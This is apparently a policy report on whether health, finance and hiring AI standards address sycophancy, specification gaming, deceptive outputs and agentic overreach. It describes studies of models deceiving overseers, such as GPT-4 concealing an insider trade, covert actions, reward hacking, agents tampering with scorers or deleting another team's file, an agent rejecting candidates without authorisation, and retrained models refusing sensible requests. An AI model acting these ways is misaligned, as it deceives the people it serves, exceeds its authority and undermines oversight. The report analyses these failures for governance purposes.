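The FSB's sentence is broader than specification gaming. Suppose a lender tells an agent to reduce the number of overdue loans. The agent might phone borrowers at midnight, which is unexpected but might get some loans repaid. Or it might move the due dates so that the same unpaid loans no longer count as overdue. The sentence covers both, but only moving the due dates is specification gaming, because the number improves while the lender is no better off. The sentence is coded *named* here because the core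 of specification gaming is meeting a stated goal in a way its author did not intend. This is a generous reading, and a stricter coder could reasonably choose *covered indirectly*.

Dropping the comparison with employees was probably an improvement. A manager who tells an employee to reduce overdue loans usually doesn't need to add that changing the due dates doesn't count, and the comparison encourages firms to leave the same things unsaid to an agent. It was never entirely reassuring, though, because employees game targets too. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. Banks have long had reason to check sales figures that they pay people to raise, and similar checks would be useful with agents.

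None of the 12 practices is specifically about goals or rewards. The practice on performance management calls for regular testing and monitoring, which might reveal gaming if the firm measured something other than the target it gave the agent. The approval triggers might also stop some gaming, for instance if the agent needed a person's consent to change a due date.

### Sycophancy and deceptive outputs

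The table counts recommended controls as required, as it does for the hospital guidance. The FSB codes are based on the June draft's summary of the practices and on press accounts of the final report.

| Failure | FINRA | Control or test from FINRA | FSB | Control or test from the FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Covered indirectly | Review of prompts and outputs | Covered indirectly | General performance testing |
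| Specification gaming | Named | Tracking of actions; no test of rewards | Named, in broad terms | General performance testing and approval triggers |
| Deceptive output | Covered indirectly | Tracking of actions and decisions | Covered indirectly | Explainability and monitoring |
| Agentic overreach | Named | Access monitoring and guardrails; no test | Named | Approval triggers, and a case study of one insurer's tests |

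An agent can commit both of the failures that finance names while nobody is watching. Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so a list of risks drawn up around autonomous agents, like FINRA's most detailed one, is unlikely to include it. Yet the most common use that FINRA found among its members, summarising documents, normally involves a user. A broker might upload an annuity contract, remark that the surrender charges look low, and ask for a summary. If the assistant then plays down the charges, the client could end up with the wrong product even if every sentence in the summary is true.

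If a brokerage stores prompts, as FINRA suggests, it could find the broker's remark about low charges in the log. A hospital's event report might leave out such a remark. But a reviewer checking for errors or bias will usually read one answer at a time, and FINRA doesn't suggest repeating the request without the remark.

FINRA's definition of bias does not cover outputs skewed by the user's opinion either. It covers outputs that are skewed or incorrect because of a model's design or because of limited, inaccurate or outdated data. FINRA also lists personalisation, in which firms tailor products or content to a customer's preferences and circumstances, among the common uses of generative AI. A personalised tool may reasonably show more technology funds to an investor who likes technology shares, but it should not describe those funds as safer because the investor likes them. A firm that measured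 only customer satisfaction might miss the difference.

The nearest item in the FSB's final report is workforce deskilling, one of the risks DIGIT identifies. Deskilling is related to overreliance. An analyst who has stopped reading company accounts will struggle to check an AI system's reading of them, especially if the system repeats the analyst's own hunch. But as with the WHO's warning about automation bias, the risk described is in the staff.

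FINRA's controls address deceptive outputs slightly better. FINRA defines hallucination as information that is "inaccurate or misleading" but presented as fact. "Misleading" could describe a deceptive output, but the definition doesn't refer to the model's goals, so it doesn't name deception. FINRA's suggestion that firms track what agents do is more useful. If a compliance agent reports that it has reviewed 300 emails and its log shows 180, the firm can catch the false report by comparing them. The log has to come from the systems the agent used, because the firm is checking the agent's own account of its work.

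The code for the FSB on deceptive outputs is provisional. Many models now display their reasoning before they answer, and the displayed steps may not match how the model reached the answer. A warning about this would name the failure if it described reasoning that misleads a reviewer in a way that serves the model's objective. Such a warning would fit best in the FSB's practice on explainability, which has a chapter and an annex of examples. In summary, the practice is for firms to understand how their systems produce outcomes, choose more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, and consider other controls where it isn't. This treats the main difficulty as opacity, where nobody can tell how the system reached its result. Displayed reasoning can instead give the reviewer a clear but misleading explanation and no particular reason to doubt it.

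### Bank model risk guidance

In 2011, long before generative AI, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance that American banks should keep an inventory of their models, document them, and have people independent of the developers validate them. Validation consists of examining whether the model's design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened. The underlying principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed.

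Comparing a model's output with real outcomes is a good defence against some specification gaming. A credit model might do well on the measure its developers chose while the loans it favours go bad, and the defaults would expose the problem. Effective challenge is the closest thing finance has to an institutional remedy for sycophancy, though the agencies designed it for people. It depends on a reviewer willing to tell the developers they are wrong. The FSB lists document summarisation and review among the current uses of AI in finance. If a reviewer uses an assistant to read the developers' documentation and tells it that the model looks fine, the assistant may agree and weaken the challenge, even though nobody has broken a rule.

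It was debatable whether the 2011 text covered generative AI, because the text defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A paragraph of advice from a chatbot fits that definition badly, unlike a credit score or a loss forecast.

In April 2026, the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance now in force, so for those tools the four failures count as "out of scope" rather than "absent". Banks' general risk-management duties still apply, but they don't describe how an agent might exceed its authority.

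The exclusion leaves some kinds of AI in scope. Banks use decision trees and neural networks to score credit, as the FSB describes, and these are neither generative nor agentic. But sycophancy, agentic overreach and most deceptive outputs arise in tools that converse or act, which credit-scoring models don't do. The banking agencies have therefore kept in scope the models least prone to these failures. The model guidance doesn't describe overreach, so a US bank that wants a regulator's description can use the one in the FSB's report, which covers banks, or the one FINRA wrote for brokers.

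## Which risks do employment AI standards name?

None of the main documents on AI in hiring and worker management names any of the four failures. Most of them deal with discrimination, some almost exclusively. Several also have more legal force than the health and finance documents. A New York employer that uses software to rank applicants may be legally required to have it audited every year, whereas no hospital has to follow the Joint Commission's guidance. But the audit only checks whether the software selects some groups less often than others, so it would not detect software that treats groups evenly but chooses the wrong people from each.

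### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 5, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). It covers tools that produce a "simplified output" about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors. The law therefore doesn't cover a tool if the employer gives its score the same weight as an interview.

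An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit has five steps:

1. Collect records of real candidates, from this employer or from others that use the tool. Test data will do if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result.
2. Count the applicants in each sex category, in each race or ethnicity category, and in each combination of the two, such as Asian women.
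3. Divide the number selected in each group by the number who applied. This is the group's selection rate.
4. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. This is the impact ratio.
5. Report how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. In 1978, US federal agencies set out a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool is below that threshold, and if it still selected 60 men, it would have to select at least 48 women to reach it.

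Some tools score every candidate without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides those shares in the same way.

New York's rule sets no minimum ratio. The department gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The employer would have to publish that ratio on its website. Local Law 144 would not stop it from using the tool, though other discrimination laws might.

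### What the impact ratio leaves out

The ratio depends only on how many people in each group applied and how many the tool selected, so it doesn't measure whether the selected people can do the job.

Suppose a tool favors the style of machine-written applications. 100 women and 100 men apply for an accounting job, and 50 people in each group had a chatbot write their cover letters. The tool selects those 100 people. Both selection rates are 0.50, so the ratio between them is 1.0, and the tool passes with the best possible result. But the employer has rejected everyone who wrote their own letter, perhaps including the best accountants. Researchers have found a similar preference in language models in experiments with résumés.

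A tool could easily learn to favor polished prose if its developer trained it to predict which applicants recruiters had liked, and those recruiters had liked polished prose. Favoring polish would then improve the tool's training score, whether or not it helped the tool find good accountants. Like the pneumonia model, this is a borderline case of specification gaming. The bias audit would also miss a clearer case if it affected every group equally.

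The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes real tools with this weakness. Some developers trained hiring tools on videos of successful employees, and researchers found that applicants could raise their scores by wearing glasses or adding books to the shelf behind them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently got high scores from one tool while reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German. These are cases of people gaming a tool rather than a model gaming its objective, but they were possible only because the scores depended on something other than ability.

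American discrimination law considers whether a selection method relates to the job, but usually only after someone has shown that the method disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then justify the method. A tool with an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group would be unlikely to reach that stage.

The city designed the Local Law 144 audit to measure discrimination, and these limits don't make it a bad test for that. The California committee recounts one case of such discrimination, in which Amazon decided in 2015 against automating its hiring after finding that its system excluded women. The developers had trained the system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The audit can also catch specification gaming and sycophancy by accident, but only where they produce a difference between groups. If a tool's shortcut favours men, their selection rate rises and the women's ratio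 falls. The same could happen if a tool agreed with recruiters who preferred men.

### Federal guidance, California and Illinois

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, issued guidance on hiring software in 2022 and 2023. The first document covered disability, and the second covered how the four-fifths rule applies to algorithms. The EEOC removed both from its website in January 2025, after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The statutes still apply, and applicants can still sue under them. Because the guidance was about discrimination, withdrawing it removed no warning about the four failures, but it did make state law more important to employers.

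The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced the approval of rules that prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates against a protected group. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* quotes their definition of an automated system, which includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. This definition is much broader than New York's and could include an assistant whose advice a recruiter only considers, which is where sycophancy is most likely.

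Law firms describe the California rules on testing differently. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-bias testing as a requirement. *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (Fox Rothschild, 2025) says only that evidence of such testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. The quality, recency and scope of the tests all matter. The title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes the likely effect. This testing clause gives an employer that expects to be sued a strong reason to test for bias, but no reason to test for anything else.

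One of California's own examples shows how narrow the concern is. Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes a passage warning that systems that analyse an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. The passage omits the more basic objection that a facial expression may have little to do with whether someone can manage a warehouse.

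The California rules extend liability to an employer's "agents", meaning people or companies that act for the employer, such as recruitment firms. A keyword search for "agents" will find this provision, but the word does not refer to AI agents here.

Separate California privacy rules come closer to requiring that a tool work. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that from January 1, 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring must offer applicants a way to opt out or a human appeal. They are exempt if they use the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Only an employer that relied on this exemption, rather than offering appeals, would have a reason to check whether its tool picks good accountants.

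Illinois has a shorter law, an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and they must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The amendment requires no audit or other test. All four failures are therefore coded *absent*, a code that none of the health or finance documents received.

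### Colorado's human review

Colorado instead gives rejected applicants a way to challenge the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires employers to notify applicants that they use a covered tool and to explain the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection. Employers must also offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". This rule against overreliance is stronger than the automation-bias clause in the EU's AI Act because it governs what the reviewer does, not only what the reviewer is aware of.

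The act also requires developers to tell employers about a tool's known limitations, including "known risks". A developer that had measured sycophancy in its screening tool would presumably have to disclose the result. The act goes further than the hospital guidance, under which a hospital has to ask for this information. But the act doesn't require developers to test for sycophancy, and a developer that never tested for it has no result to disclose.

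Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the rules presume a tool's score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it beforehand. The employer can rebut this by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has gone against the tool's output also helps.

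An employer could have all this evidence and still be using a sycophantic tool. Suppose a recruiter spends an hour on an application, decides that the candidate is weak, and says so when she asks an AI assistant for a score. The assistant returns a low score. The employer's records would show a careful, independent human review and a matching score, but not that the score just repeated the recruiter's opinion.

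The act also leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that affects the decision. This exemption is reasonable for a tool that sorts applications by date, but it may also cover an assistant that summarises interviews, and a recruiter's passing remark could easily influence its summaries.

The August 11 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how human review might deal with specification gaming. If a tool malfunctioned, the employer could correct it and rerun the decision. If it used the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably look at further evidence from the applicant. But in an example about a shop's credit card, the reviewer finds that the system worked as expected and doesn't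 have to examine the underlying evidence.

The tool that rewards machine-written letters also works as its developer built it. A rejected accountant would have to suspect that it had considered the wrong factor and say so in her request. The draft rules would have helped her somewhat by requiring employers to give specific reasons for a rejection. They also barred automated tools from assisting the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules do the same. The reviewer therefore can't ask an AI assistant to confirm that the rejection was right, which removes one opportunity for sycophancy.

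The act takes effect in January, but enforcement may not begin immediately. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not final as of December 3. LawFuel reports that a court has also paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law.

The 2024 act that this one replaced would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Those programmes were about algorithmic discrimination, so the repeal probably removed little coverage of the four failures, although a risk programme is a natural place to add a newly discovered one.

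### The EU, Britain and the psychologists' standard

The EU's AI Act has two employment entries in its list of high-risk uses. One covers recruitment and selection, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The other covers tools that are used to decide on promotion and dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor workers' performance. The entries describe uses, not failures, but a tool on the list is subject to the Act's duties on risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, which might catch any of the four failures.

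The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban applies in every sector and is aimed at more serious conduct than an assistant exaggerating how many applications it has read. A ban on systems that infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, has applied since February 2025. The employment duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

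In March 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published voluntary guidance for employers on buying and using hiring tools. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* warns about bias, excluding applicants who lack digital skills or access, and discriminatory targeting of job advertisements. It recommends impact assessments, bias audits, performance testing and continued monitoring. Performance testing usefully adds to a bias audit because it at least prompts employers to ask whether the tool does its job.

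In 2023 the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for psychologists who design employment tests, published voluntary recommendations on AI-based assessments for selecting employees. Scores should predict job performance accurately, be consistent and fair, and come with enough documentation for someone to audit how the developer produced them.

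The main method is validation, in which the employer compares applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. An employer could hire accountants with a range of scores from the cover-letter tool and rate their work after a year. If the high scorers did no better than the low scorers, the tool would fail validation, even with an impact ratio of 1.0. Validation is the best control against specification gaming in any of the employment documents, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. And if managers' ratings also reward polished prose, the tool could still look valid.

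Sycophancy is *covered indirectly*, because SIOP's emphasis on consistency would also help with it if testers compared scores with and without a recruiter's opinion attached. But testers normally check consistency by assessing the same candidate again, and the recommendations don't describe a score that changes with the recruiter's opinion.

### How the documents are coded

The table again counts recommended controls as required. For California it covers only the civil rights rules.

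| Document | Legal status, December 2026 | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Absent | Absent |
| California civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Absent | Absent |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | In force since January 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
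| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Duties start January 2027; enforcement on hold | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
| EU AI Act, employment entries | Duties originally due August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
| British recruitment guidance | Voluntary | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
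| SIOP recommendations | Voluntary | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Absent |

The New York and California documents leave out deceptive outputs because a bias test has little bearing on them. An assistant that falsely reports having read every application may still select men and women at equal rates. Colorado's rules are better on this point because the reviewer must return to the application and might discover that the assistant skipped it. The documentation SIOP calls for could also reveal skipped applications.

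### Agents that contact, screen or reject candidates

Most of these documents apply to any software that screens or rejects people, so they cover AI agents that do this. Coverage is weaker when an agent contacts candidates, and none of the documents describes an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

In one example in New York's rule, an employer wants a tool to "screen resumes and schedule interviews". The auditor calculates selection rates for the screening, but the rule requires no check on the scheduling. Colorado excludes routine scheduling and the communication of decisions unless they materially influence who gets the job. The British guidance mentions recruitment chatbots but treats them mainly as a source of bias and exclusion. The EEOC's 2022 guidance described a chatbot that rejects anyone who mentions a long gap in employment, which could screen out people whose disability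 caused the gap. That chatbot follows its programming, so the example illustrates a bad instruction rather than overreach.

Agents are likely to do more of this work. Staney reports that on December 1, 2026, OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for business customers and said they could take on "ongoing responsibilities".

Suppose an employer's screening tool picks ten candidates, and the employer asks an agent to arrange their interviews. Two candidates don't reply within a day, so the agent tells them that the job is no longer available and invites the next two on the list. Nobody authorised it to reject anyone. Colorado's law would probably cover this rejection, but an employer that thought of the agent as a scheduler might not have prepared the required notices. In New York, the next bias audit could record both candidates as selected, because the screening tool had already moved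 them forward.

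## Do the four failures occur in medicine, finance and hiring?

Researchers have produced all four failures in tests, but the evidence from the three sectors is uneven. Medicine has detailed measurements of sycophancy. The best-known demonstration of a deceptive output is a simulated stock trade, while hospitals have used in practice an algorithm that comes close to specification gaming. Most measurements of agentic overreach come from software work. Many of the tests used models two or three years old. Cheating rates among current models range from under 1% to over 60%, so an old result for one model does not reliably predict how another will behave.

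### Sycophancy

A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The right answer is that they are the same drug. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on requests like this in *When helpfulness backfires*. For 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, they asked the models for text that treated the two names as different drugs.

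GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with the false premise every time, and Llama3-8B did so in 47 of 50 cases. Ignorance can't explain much of this, because the group had found in earlier work that all five models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. In one, they told the model it could refuse, and in the other, they prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs first.

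| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama3-8B | At most 3 of 50 | 33 of 50 without the correct reason |

On its own, permission to refuse brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o above 60%, but it made little difference to the Llama models. This is encouraging for hospitals, which can usually change the standing instructions of a tool they have bought. The reminder about facts is less practical because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone would have to know in advance which fact each mistaken request gets wrong.

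They also retrained the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini went from 12 refusals to 100, and gave the correct reason in 79 of them. Llama3-8B went from 30 to 99. The improvement carried over to subjects unrelated to medicine, such as writers and their pseudonyms, and the models did about as well as before on general and medical exams.

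The retrained models were also more likely to refuse sensible requests. Of 20 such requests, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models always explained their refusals, but ward staff who used such a tool all day might disagree. Although 20 requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely, a hospital that wanted a less agreeable assistant would need to measure both how often it complies with requests it should refuse and how often it refuses sensible ones.

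It is debatable whether this counts as sycophancy, because the patient in the example never states an opinion. The false belief is built into the request, so a model that complies might just be following an instruction. The experiment does meet the stricter definition of sycophancy, since the models could identify the two names as the same drug. It doesn't test the harder case in which the evidence is mixed and the user is an expert, such as a doctor who is sure that chest pain is reflux.

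A second experiment comes closer to that case. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models gave way in about 58% of cases, but many of these were cases in which the model corrected a wrong answer. In about 15% of cases, the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The 15% figure is the one that matters to a patient, although it combines mathematics and medicine.

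All of these models are old by December 2026 standards. GPT-4's 100% compliance rate shows that a model able to give the right answer can still give the wrong one, but it doesn't estimate how often a tool that a hospital would buy today does so. Sycophancy hasn't disappeared, however. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, tested in November 2026, scored 17.0% on a general sycophancy benchmark, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company.

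Tests on investment questions have examined how stubbornly models hold their own views, which is a different fault from deferring to the client. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models balanced and unbalanced arguments about shares. Most models preferred large companies and technology stocks, and they often kept their first judgement even as contrary evidence mounted. A model can have both faults, because it might discount a contrary earnings report and still give way to a client who insists.

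The drug experiment would be easy to adapt for a broker. Two share classes of the same fund hold identical investments and differ only in charges and similar terms. A tester could check that an assistant can correctly identify the holdings as identical, then ask it why one class owns better companies than the other. For a recruiter, the tester could submit the same application twice, adding a false remark about the candidate's qualifications the second time.

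Some banks already collect a measure that sycophancy could distort. The FSB's June 2026 draft describes a regional bank whose assistant drafts the narrative for small-business loans. Loan approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable reference material, but a sycophantic assistant that repeated their own views might also score well. Agreeing with approvers wouldn't help in the bank's other test, which compared the assistant with manual review. The assistant was equally good at finding inconsistent data and signs of fraud in every test case.

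### Specification gaming

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

The researchers had records from a large teaching hospital on about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting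 the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This case appears to fit the definition of specification gaming, since the algorithm did well on the stated objective and failed at the intended one. Many people would still blame a badly chosen proxy, because the developer asked for a prediction of cost and got an accurate one. The algorithm exploited no loophole and did nothing that would have surprised someone who knew its stated objective.

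This objection doesn't distinguish the two systems, because every case of specification gaming involves an imperfect measure. A bank that judges a complaints agent by how many cases it closes has also chosen a bad proxy. A better test is whether the system searches for ways to raise its score. The health algorithm only produced a number for each patient, whereas a complaints agent can try different actions, including ones nobody at the bank had considered, until the count of closed cases goes up.

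The difference affects the remedy. Obermeyer's team worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and this single change of target reduced the bias by 84%. But an agent that searches may look for ways to exploit the new target too. The health algorithm is therefore a borderline case, like the pneumonia model that treated asthmatics as low-risk, but it is well documented and affected real patients.

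*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models used in hiring favour résumés that a language model wrote. The researchers had models rewrite human résumés and then asked models to choose between the versions. Each model tended to choose its own writing over a person's, even when the researchers controlled for quality. They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

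On its own, this result shows bias rather than gaming, because the models in the experiment had no score to raise by choosing machine-written text. They consistently favoured it, which New York's bias audit might miss. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

The preference could lead to gaming on the employer's side, as with the tool trained on recruiters' taste for polished prose, or on the applicant's side. An applicant might ask an agent to revise a résumé until an automated screener rates it highly. The agent could meet that target by adding phrases that raise the rating, without making the applicant's case any better. The experiment shows that this is possible, because wording alone changed who reached the shortlist.

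The FSB treats specification gaming as possible in finance. Its June draft lists reward hacking as one reason an agent might act wrongly, and a footnote defines it as finding a shortcut in the reward function. The FSB had therefore named specification gaming before it wrote the vaguer October sentence about agents and unexpected goals. In the draft, the FSB also warns that such errors may appear only after a firm has deployed the agent, and that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, any of which could go wrong.

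One of the draft's case studies describes a large international bank that built an agent to spot new patterns of fraud and propose rules to block them. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. Nothing suggests that the agent gamed this measure. But rules that blocked many honest payments would also reduce fraud losses, so the figure would be more convincing alongside a count of genuine customers whose cards were declined. The bank's fraud team does review every new rule before it takes effect.

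Laboratory tests leave little doubt that capable models will game business tasks when they can. The sales-quota test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is close to a case a bank might face, but how often a model cheats in it depends on how easy the researchers made cheating.

### Deceptive outputs

The best-known financial example comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research. They had GPT-4 act as a trading agent at an invented firm. A manager told the agent that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. The agent looked for good trades and found none. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The manager had already made clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable.

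GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of runs. When it reported the trade to the manager, it hid the real reason about nine times out of ten and gave another, such as market trends. If the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no. Nobody had told it to lie. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

The report to the manager is a deceptive output, because the manager's false belief protects the trade and the agent's standing as a trader. Shkolnikov's coin-flipping example is a good reason not to read too much into one such report. A high rate of concealment after illegal trades is stronger evidence than a single run, and it would be stronger still if compared with how often the agent left out its reasons after legal trades.

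The experiment is also less realistic than it looks, because the researchers designed every message to put pressure on the agent and gave it power to trade alone. In June 2026 the FSB reported little evidence of firms using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare instructions for trades. Such an agent could still present a tip as its own analysis, and the person who approved the trade would be relying on that account.

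Later work in finance has studied misconduct more than lying. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues had language models play the chief executive of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' assets to pay the firm's debts. Models differed greatly in how willing they were to do so, and they responded to profit prospects and regulation roughly as economic theory predicts for people. Choosing to misuse customers' money in a role-play isn't a deceptive output unless the model also misleads someone about it.

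The most useful measurements since 2023 come from general tests rather than tests of medical or financial work. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI counted "covert actions", in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to the people it works for. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of test cases. After the researchers trained it to read and apply a set of rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%. These results suggest that a developer can greatly reduce the measured rate of covert actions. The rate may be higher at work, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

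The problem persists in newer systems. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online and shown signs of deception.

In medicine, a model that repeats someone else's error can easily be mistaken for one that lies. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, that put more than a million prompts to nine leading models. The models sometimes repeated false medical claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. This could hurt a patient, for instance if a discharge summary copied a wrong instruction from an earlier note. Despite the title, the study doesn't show lying, because the false belief started with the person who wrote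 the note and the model gained nothing by passing it on.

A medical test of deception would need a task that the model could appear to finish by misreporting. Suppose a hospital asks an assistant to check 60 pages of a patient's history for drug allergies, and page 40 won't open. An honest assistant would report that it couldn't read the page, while a deceptive one would say that it found no allergies in the full record. The same design would work in hiring, with a stack of applications that includes one file the assistant can't read.

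An example from insurance falls somewhere between error and deception. The FSB's draft describes an invented insurer that has a language model explain the steps behind its handling of claims. The insurer knows of research showing that a model's stated steps may not be its real ones, so it keeps a person between the model and the customer. The example describes unreliable explanations rather than deceptive outputs, because it doesn't mention any gain to the model from the mismatch.

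### Agentic overreach

In finance, a real company, the life insurer in the FSB's final report, has tested its agents. They tried to reach unauthorised systems only when manipulated, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent oversteps when no one is manipulating it. DIGIT's account also gives no rate that another insurer could compare with its own.

The FSB's June draft describes another invented firm, whose agent might act outside its assigned tasks. The firm gives the agent a short, fixed list of operational tasks and pairs it with a language model that advises on the next step. If the language model makes something up, the agent may repeat a task, do tasks in the wrong order or try to work outside its assigned range. This is closer to overreach than the insurer's test was, because no attacker is involved, although the cause is an error by the language model.

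Gray Swan's figures cover many more models, but they don't come from tests of specific sectors. The company gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Strictly speaking, only the last is overreach. The other two are specification gaming, and the headline rate combines all three.

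The two failures occur together in one scenario. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Free space increased, so by that measure the agent had succeeded. A clinic's scheduling agent would be doing much the same thing if it cancelled someone else's appointment to make room.

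The rates below are each model's average over the 25 scenarios. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
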